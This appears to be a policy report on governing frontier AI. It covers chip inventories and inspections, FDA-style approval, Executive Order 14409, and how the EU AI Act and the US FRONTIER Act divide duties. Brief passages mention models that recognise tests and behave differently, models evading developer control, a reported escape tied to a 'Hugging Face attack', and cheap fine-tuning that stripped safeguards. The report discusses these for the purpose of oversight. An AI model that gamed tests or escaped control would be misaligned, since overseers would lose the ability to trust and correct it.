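Krawec rated voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States sometimes give the IAEA more information than they have to, such as details of trade in uranium ore. AI developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports and test results. They might do so to avoid stricter laws, but they would decide what to leave out.

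The inventory is the least feasible of the three for now. A nuclear plant must give the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material, and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors find. An AI data centre could submit a confidential list of its chips and other hardware. If it had 80,000 chips in January, bought 30,000 and scrapped 5,000, it should have 105,000 in December. If inspectors found 101,000, the operator would have to explain where the other 4,000 went.

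Counting chips should be easier than measuring nuclear material, some of which gets stuck in pipes, but the count has to be quite accurate. At the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 missing H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is large enough to need scrutiny, in about two years. Those chips are less than 4% of the total, so a small discrepancy at one data centre could hide such a run.

A public database is the most feasible of these tools but the least likely to uncover a secret project, because it contains only what someone has already published. An inventory could reveal missing chips, but Krawec thinks it would require a central body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists. She also points out that there are no formal standards for inspectors to check compliance against.

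The IAEA's main strength is that it checks what a state declares against the agency's own inspections and against public information, so a false declaration goes undetected only if it is consistent with both. Krawec recommends the same approach for AI. For example, satellite pictures that show a data centre giving off heat would cast doubt on a declaration that it was idle.

### When inspection doesn't settle the matter

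Iran shows the limits of even good inspection. It started a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which Iranian whistleblowers revealed. The IAEA then inspected the sites and found that Iran had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Wasil explains, the IAEA can't punish a country itself, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and long negotiations followed. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections, but the United States withdrew two years later.

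Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA inspectors' main findings. The governments involved disagreed about details, such as whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and about what to do. Brundage favours an IAEA for AI but doesn't expect it to resolve such conflicts.

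The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can launch an inspection at 12 hours' notice, a stronger power than most AI proposals include. In 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia supported Syria and stricter measures stalled in the Security Council. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil reports that the OPCW opened no official investigation into that allegation.

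These cases are especially worrying for AI because the main developers are in the United States and China, which both have vetoes in the Security Council. An AI agency that relied on the Council to punish violations could do very little to either country. Trager and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem because each member would enforce the rules through its own trade law. Nobody could veto a Japanese import ban, although Japan might decide that a trade war with the United States wasn't worth it.

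Inspection can still be useful. Wasil argues that agreements can work for decades even if compliance is intermittent, and thinks AI governance may need to last only long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems. Brundage thinks it is at least plausible that the 2016 deal would have prevented the bombing if the deal had survived.

He also raises the question of warning time. The deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which would have left time to negotiate if it broke the rules. A large training run also gives some warning, since it takes months. But a developer that already has a powerful model might be able to do something dangerous with it in hours or even seconds. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a company had quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research. Counting chips would not have revealed the poor monitoring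 that OpenAI employees reportedly complained about before the Hugging Face attack.

### Ways around chip-based checks

All the plans based on compute become weaker as training requires less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

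This creates a problem for Belfield's threshold, which he expected governments to raise over time so that it covered only a few frontier models. Raising it would keep the burden on companies small, but models with the abilities of today's most dangerous ones would eventually fall below it. To keep covering those models, governments would have to lower the threshold, which would in time apply to universities and start-ups. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

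Scher and colleagues propose the research ban because their limit of 16 chips would soon become ineffective without it. Those chips can perform about 2 × 10²³ calculations (FLOP) in a year, a fifth of the prohibited amount. If the computing needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after about 18 months a hidden cluster of 16 chips could train, within a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved roughly two years' worth of computing by itself.

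A less drastic response is to accept that control will be temporary. The developers with the most chips will probably still be the first to reach a dangerous ability. If regulators examine their models, other people get some time to prepare before the ability spreads. Ho and colleagues suggested using advanced models during that time to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

A developer could also spread training over many sites, for example by using 50 data centres with 2,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. None of the 50 would be especially noticeable. Brundage expects that tracking the world's ten largest data centres would be feasible, but that tracking the top hundred would be much harder, let alone the top thousand. Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the things that would undermine his plan.

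Inspectors can deal with part of this problem by tracking chips instead of buildings. If a registry records who owns each chip, spreading chips across many sites doesn't hide them. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, a developer would need 6,250 separate sites to keep 100,000 H100s out of monitored facilities. But companies have already sold a great many chips that no registry covers, so Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption data and intelligence agencies. Belfield's registry would begin with the newest chips, which is easier but leaves the older ones unaccounted for.

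Secret state projects are probably the hardest case. A government can hide a data centre on a military base, keep inspectors out and forbid its employees to talk. Scher and colleagues think large secret facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they appreciate the strategic value of superintelligence. They see this as a reason to reach an agreement soon, while there is less to find.

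The regulator would rely on many kinds of evidence, including short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. Whistleblowers exposed Iran's nuclear programme, and a frontier AI project also needs a lot of electricity and many specialists, which could make it harder to hide. But Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well their measures would work. If leaders suspected that a rival was secretly building superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

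## Would FDA-style approval suit frontier models?

Even if inspectors could find every large training run, a regulator would still have to decide which models developers may release. Under proposals for an "FDA for AI", the regulator would use approval regulation, as drug regulators do, which combines required tests with a veto over sales.

A government can also require tests without this veto. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, developers of the most powerful models had to report certain test results but did not need permission to release a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that testing rules and a veto reinforce each other. Drug companies follow the rules for trials closely because they can't sell a drug without good results. A company with more drugs in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

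### How drug approval works

A company with a promising molecule tests it on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for toxic effects, usually in people who don't have the disease. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. The company then sends the FDA a huge file of evidence, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can still demand more trials, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

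The FDA puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its drug is safe. This mattered in 1960, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the company had not provided enough evidence of safety. The drug severely harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children, according to *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, by Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Javorsky wants frontier developers to bear the same burden of proof.

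Congress gave the FDA these powers in stages. From 1906, officials could act only against drugs already on sale. In 1938, after a badly prepared medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required the FDA to review drugs before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof that a drug works.

### How sure should the regulator be?

Let *p* be the probability that a product is safe, *B* the benefit to society if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Approving the product brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. If refusing it counts as zero, the regulator should approve when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as:

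*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the regulator should approve any product that is more than 50% likely to be safe. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the product has to be more than 99% likely to be safe.

The company's threshold is usually lower. Suppose *H* is 99 times *B*, and the company receives the whole benefit but pays for only a tenth of the harm. It would want to sell at any *p* above 9.9/10.9, or about 0.91. This gap is the reason for a veto, since the company would otherwise stop testing too soon.

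People who agree about a model's test results can still disagree about *H*, and therefore about whether to release the model. Someone who mainly fears expensive hacking might accept a *p* of 0.9. Someone who fears human extinction might put *H* at a million times *B*, and would then need *p* above 0.999999. It is hard to imagine evidence that could justify such confidence, so approval regulation on those terms would amount to a ban.

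### Why tests miss rare harms

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *r* of its uses. The chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. So after *n* tests without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Failures per million uses at that rate |
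|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in a million | 1 |

Drug trials, like tests of AI models, can miss rare failures. A trial with 3,000 patients could easily miss a fatal side effect that occurs once in 5,000 patients. But that side effect would harm one patient at a time, and the FDA could withdraw the drug after the first reports. Withdrawal offers less protection against a model that might do catastrophic damage the first time it fails.

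The number of tests also affects the approval decision. Suppose the regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to fail dangerously once in 10,000 uses. After 30,000 tests without a failure, *p* is about 0.95. That is high enough for approval if *H* equals *B*, but too low if *H* is 99 times *B*. The regulator would need about 46,000 tests without a failure to reach 0.99.

Running 46,000 short tests on software is much cheaper than recruiting 46,000 patients. But the calculation holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thousands of slightly different versions of one question provide little more evidence than a single test. Real use also differs from short tests, because attackers keep trying until they find a request that works, and an agent may need hours or days for each task.

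A further problem is that a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave differently. Carpenter and Ezell worry that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. If so, more tests would not help. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous but will recognise and pass every test. Good results can't reduce that 2%, so *p* can't rise above 0.98. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the regulator would have to refuse the model however well it did in tests.

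Carpenter and Ezell suggest that evidence could also come from studying a model's internal workings or observing it in conditions closer to real use. These methods are less mature than clinical trials, and when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, studies of internal workings had mostly involved small models.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Approval works for drugs partly because the molecule sold in pharmacies is the same one tested in trials, so the experience of thousands of patients is evidence about the same product. AI models keep changing, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear rule for when a changed model needs fresh approval. It is also hard to tell how much an incident with one version reveals about the others.

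Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Doctors have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, and can measure it and estimate how likely it is. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could cause harm, and nobody can estimate how likely many of the known ones are. The decision rule is then of little use, because the regulator has no good estimate of either *p* or *H*. Experts can try to make the model misbehave, but they will mostly test for dangers they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

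A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas harm from a model could spread to people who have never used it. A thief could also copy a model that failed its tests, while a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run as well as for release. They also think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines, which supports the case for a global regulator.

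The regulator would also need a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing like that level of scrutiny. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish testing a drug once it is on sale. Companies promised 85 further studies of the drugs it approved in 2008, but had fulfilled only 26 of those promises five years later.

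Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, partly because frontier training is hard to hide and few companies can afford it. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports. As researchers develop better tests, a regulator could build a list of dangers it can measure.

The FDA now approves many drugs on the basis of early signs, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because researchers think these signs predict what patients care about, such as living longer. AI has no well-established early sign of catastrophe, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this one of the two biggest obstacles to an FDA for AI. The other is enforcing the rules on testing and release.

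A gradual approach may take too long. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Congress acted after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst AI risks might create a situation that is hard to escape. The lighter rules would still help while a regulator learned, but they would offer little protection against an early catastrophe.

### What to borrow from the FDA, and what to avoid

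In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, looks for FDA methods worth copying. It takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It concludes that FDA-style checks fit best where AI has a specific use, because a regulator can test whether a finished product is safe and effective for that use. For foundation models, the institute thinks financial regulation may be a better guide, since it deals with risks to a whole system. The institute would at least require developers to document their models so that regulators could evaluate the products built on them.

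The institute's strongest argument is that a regulator has the most power before a product is sold. The FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on the market. A rich technology company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it can't ignore a regulator that controls whether it may sell at all. Approval also produces knowledge by making companies do research they would otherwise skip. Before the FDA required evidence, nobody knew much about the way many medicines worked.

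The institute also wants regulators to ask whether AI products work, since a product with no real benefit doesn't justify any risk. This is a good question to ask about a biopsy tool, but it is much harder to answer for a general-purpose model, because its benefit depends on uses nobody has thought of yet.

In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, Thierer and Chilson argued against copying the FDA. They argued that a new agency would have no special expertise to offer, because judging AI in transport requires different knowledge from judging AI in music, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. They also expected the leading companies to shape the rules and use them to burden smaller rivals. They thought formal reviews would be too slow, because developers update their systems weekly or even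 daily, and many audits would be out of date before they were complete.

The argument about expertise is strong against an agency that regulates every use of AI. It is much weaker against a body that regulates only the building of frontier models and leaves their use in hospitals to the FDA, because testing whether a model can evade its developer's controls is a specialised skill.

The argument about big companies is harder to answer, and supporters of approval accept part of it. The AI Now Institute noted that the FDA's requirements hinder competition and that drug companies' fees help pay for its reviews. Javorsky pointed out that the cost of approval shuts out many smaller drug companies. She also named regulators' growing caution as a key reason that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Officials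 get the blame for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for rejecting a useful one, so they may act as if *H* were larger than it is.

### Testing under Executive Order 14409

The United States introduced a much milder process in 2026. President Trump had planned to sign an order in May but called it off hours before the announcement, worried that it would harm American companies competing with China. A draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to at most 30 days.

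The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

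| | Drug approval | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to take part? | Yes, if it wants to sell the drug | No |
| What do the tests cover? | Safety and effectiveness | Hacking ability |
| Who does the testing? | The company, under the FDA's rules | Federal agencies |
| Can the government refuse? | Yes | The order gives it no such power |

The White House said that it had completed the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, and it briefed selected companies three days later. It had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Mitchell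 (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering including them.

It is not entirely clear who will do the testing. Axios's sources expected officials from various parts of the administration to take part, with no single office in charge. The Commerce Department has a specialist testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

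In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision.

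### Is the American process worse than an FDA for AI?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the process "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is in some ways worse than formal licensing. OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, and Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 after the government imposed export controls. Cato complains that outsiders don't know what made these models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

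Cato also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, which it considers slow and open to political abuse. But it points out that a formal process would at least have technical criteria, public reasons, a chance to appeal and oversight by Congress. Under the current system, a company that declines a "voluntary" test may fear that the government will punish it some other way.

Others share parts of this view. Thierer called the process a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called it a system of "soft compliance", because a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Her comments appear in 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, which adds that officials had to approve each organisation's early access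 to GPT-5.6.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, defended the order. He called the shorter review "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The delay to GPT-5.6 later that month makes this less convincing. Sacks also said the order was meant only for models with a big jump in hacking ability, and that minor updates would not need review. Outsiders can't check that claim while the threshold is classified.

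The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more neutral. It notes that early access could help the government find vulnerabilities sooner and that companies might benefit from working more closely with security agencies. But it warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass tests it had seen, but that is not a reason to hide its procedures or its reasoning. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it kept the framework private.

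Cato is right that the process lacks basic legal protections, but its examples do not show that the framework works badly. The government restricted both models in June, before the framework was complete, and it used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. A formal approval law would not remove that power unless Congress also limited it. Full FDA-style approval could also delay more models, and for far longer than 30 days.

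Cato wants Congress to create a process that has clear limits and applies only to significant risks. Published criteria would also help a global body, because it can't build common standards on American tests that other governments aren't allowed to see.

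## Where could the line between creators and users be drawn?

Even with good safety tests, a global regulator would need a rule for deciding which companies must take them. The laboratory that trains a general-purpose model is clearly a creator, and a hospital that subscribes to a chatbot is a user. A start-up that retrains the model on X-rays is harder to classify, as is a laboratory that sells its own medical app. A badly drawn line could leave such companies with two regulators doing the same work, or with no regulator.

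### Compute, capability and modification

Many laws start with training compute, counting a company as a creator if it trains a model with more than a set number of calculations (FLOP). The company knows months ahead whether a planned training run will cross the threshold, and a regulator can count chips without understanding the model. A high threshold also exempts small companies. At the chip speed assumed earlier and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, while one of 10²² FLOP would cost about $14,000.

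Compute is only a rough guide to danger. As algorithms improve, equally capable models will need less training compute and fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by running it longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

Under a capability test, a company would be a creator if its model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen. This would cover a small but dangerous model and exclude a large harmless one. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, so the regulator would need some other rule to decide whose models to test.

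The methods for measuring models are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal rules and found it far more detailed on overriding state laws than on measuring models or defining thresholds. Executive Order 14409 relies on a capability test for hacking, but the test's threshold is secret.

Neither test fully covers a company that changes someone else's model. A modification test would treat that company as a creator if it changed the model enough. This seems fair to the original developer, who can hardly be held responsible for a model that another company has largely rebuilt.

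It is hard to decide how much a user must change a model to count as a creator, because a small change can affect safety more than a large one. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A company could spend millions of dollars teaching the same model Finnish contract law without making it any more dangerous.

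### Spending and the cost of preventing harm

The line could also be drawn by how much a company spends on AI, a test suggested by the earlier argument for regulating companies. A regulator can check spending from the accounts, and spending changes less from month to month than a company's list of models. But spending shows what a company can afford rather than what it is doing, so Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only spending on broadly capable models.

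Spending tests also miss cheap but important work. Retraining a published model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $42 million at the prices above. A firm could do that every year and stay far below a $1 billion threshold.

A different approach comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in a general-purpose model makes 500 medical tools overlook the same drug interaction. The developer could fix the model for $2 million, while the toolmakers would each have to spend $50,000 to find and correct the error, or $25 million in total. By this rule, the developer should be responsible.

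If a tool fails only on images from one hospital's ageing scanner, the hospital is better placed than the developer to fix the problem. It might recalibrate the scanner for $5,000, whereas the developer would have to learn about scanners all over the world.

This test puts responsibility where it does the most good, and lets a developer and a hospital be responsible for different failures of the same product. But it works better for courts than for regulators. A judge can ask who could have prevented an accident after it happens, while a regulator has to tell companies their duties in advance, often before anyone knows what will go wrong or what a remedy would cost.

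Liability law can distinguish developers from deployers while covering both. A draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn has separate sections on the liability of each, with a special rule for deployers.

### Purpose and kind of risk

The FDA's test of intended purpose would make a company a user once it gives a model a particular job. Sector regulators know this test well, and the test puts the duties on the company that knows most about the job. The *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, takes a similar approach and would let agency heads make rules on uses of algorithmic decision systems that are likely to contribute to violations of the laws their agencies enforce.

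Purpose works less well for defining creators. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a test based on purpose can identify its developer only by elimination. Such a test also lets a company avoid sector rules by claiming that its product has no specific purpose, as the makers of general chatbots do with health questions.

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed dividing the work by kind of risk. An international agency would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave other issues to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Projects below a significant capability threshold would not need this kind of regulation.

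Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, suggested a similar division within the United States. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

This division fits Oates's principle that the level of government should match the reach of the harm. It also makes agreement easier. China and the United States are unlikely to agree on what a chatbot may say about politics, but both have reason to stop chatbots from helping terrorists make a virus.

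Drawing the line by kind of risk is difficult because one flaw can cause several kinds of harm. A model that deceives the people testing it might later cause a cyberattack or a wrong diagnosis. The size of the harm doesn't determine which regulator should be responsible either. An update that made hundreds of triage tools understate the danger of chest pain could kill more people than many cyberattacks, yet medical regulators would still be the right ones to handle those tools. Kind of risk is therefore a better guide to what each regulator should look for than to which companies it should regulate.

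### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act combines several of these tests. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses:

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | The company that develops the model | The company that supplies the AI system for that use |
| What are they? | Document the model, inform integrators, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data | Manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements |
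| Who enforces them? | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Mainly national authorities |
| When do they apply? | From August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Act calls the company in either column the "provider". Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties, such as following the instructions, having competent people oversee the system and watching for problems.

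The dates in the last column come from an amendment that entered into force in July 2026. It delayed the rules for listed uses such as recruitment until December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. Creators therefore face binding EU duties well before most suppliers of high-risk systems do.

Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act, a model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to qualify, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute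 if it is capable enough.

This is a sensible way to avoid the problem with capability tests. The regulator can use compute to decide whose models to look at first, and evidence about capability to correct mistakes in either direction.

National authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk uses, and in regulated fields those authorities are usually the existing sector regulators. For example, financial supervisors oversee high-risk AI that banks use in financial services, and the authorities for medical devices normally oversee AI in those devices.

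Under the EU's AI Act, a medical device counts as high-risk if it contains AI and an outside body has to assess it before sale. This includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The outside body, often a private company approved by a member state, would check the device against medical device law and the AI Act together. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements and regulate their AI through medical device law instead. That would leave even more of the oversight to the medical device system.

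The division is harder to apply when one company builds both the model and the product. The original Act let the AI Office supervise such products. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the amendment made the office solely responsible for many of them, but not for medical devices and other products with their own EU safety laws.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Under the AI Act, a company can become a provider by changing someone else's work in two ways. One is by giving a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier then has to cooperate with the company, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such a change. This gives suppliers a reason to forbid high-risk uses in their contracts.

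In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If a laboratory trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company would become a provider by using more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't find out the figure for one of the most powerful models, it uses a third of 10²⁵ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold at first.

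When a company heavily modifies a general-purpose model, its duties depend on the original model. For an ordinary model, the company has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. For one of the most powerful models, it takes on the full duties to test for and reduce systemic risks.

Most start-ups can easily tell that the one-third rule does not make them providers, because ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. But the rule would also exclude the fine-tuning on ten examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. It seems that three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute and together nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming its provider. The figure is only guidance, so the Commission can change it without amending the Act, and courts do not have to follow it.

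### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July.

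The bill then adds duties according to a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly independent audit |
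| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also let a licensed outside organisation keep assessing its control of catastrophic risks |

The figures include affiliated companies, so splitting a business into subsidiaries would not lower them. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defended the link to research and development spending as a way to spare start-ups. The sponsors' June draft had instead used annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

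But the bill's heavier duties still depend on revenue as well as spending. A laboratory could spend $20 billion on a secret project and escape them because it had sold almost nothing. It might face less commercial pressure to cut corners, but having few customers would not make its models safer.

Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The FRONTIER Act directs officials to consider better algorithms, yet better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If dangerous abilities came to require only 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to lower the threshold.

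The bill is also unclear about how its threshold treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. It counts the computing used for both the original training and later changes. If the company had to include the original developer's computing, a start-up that spent $14,000 tuning a model already above 10²⁶ would become a frontier developer. Congress could avoid this by adding something like the EU's one-third rule.

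The bill does improve on California's law in one respect, by treating any loss of control over a frontier model as a serious safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack would therefore be much more likely to count, if the model was above the threshold.

### Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act

The Act's main duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines by the size and type of harm. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give unusual help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. An error in medical software that injured 60 patients would not normally qualify.

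The outside organisations would judge whether a very large developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is much like the comparison of benefit and harm in the discussion of drug approval, and it has the same problem that people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of danger.

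An emergency order would by default apply to every modified version of the model, however small the change, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The Secretary could also restrict particular uses, which would give the regulator of creation some control over how people used a model, at least for a while.

The FRONTIER Act makes these orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The FDA could presumably still keep a medical product off the market if it was unsafe for patients. So a sector regulator and the Commerce Department could act on the same model for different reasons.

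### What the bill leaves to the states

The sponsors have changed their minds about where federal authority should end. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but let them regulate how people use it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law covers how AI is built, but it has little to do with catastrophes.

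The July bill drew the line mainly by kind of risk. States could not impose new duties on developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. California's training data law would probably survive, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The campaign group Public Knowledge supported the bill after this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

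The bill expressly lets states regulate the use of AI by deployers and users, for example through consumer protection, privacy and civil rights law. States could also protect children, set rules for their own governments' use of AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. A state could require a hospital to tell patients about an AI diagnosis, but it could not use that law to regulate how the developer trains or releases the model.

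A failed Utah bill by Fiefia shows how the division might work. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and, for some popular chatbots, publish plans to protect children. The July version of the federal bill would have blocked the requirements for safety plans and incident reports. The requirement for child protection plans would probably have survived, even though it also applies to developers.

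The line between developers and deployers can be hard to draw. For the purpose of overriding state law, a "developer" is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that is solely a deployer. The definition sets no minimum amount of compute, so a radiology start-up that tunes its own model could be a developer without being a frontier developer.

The clause on incident reports also mentions failures of safety measures in any AI model. A court might therefore decide that a state can't require the start-up to report them, although the sponsors seem to have had catastrophes in mind. Broadband Breakfast asks, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), whether the protections for state privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

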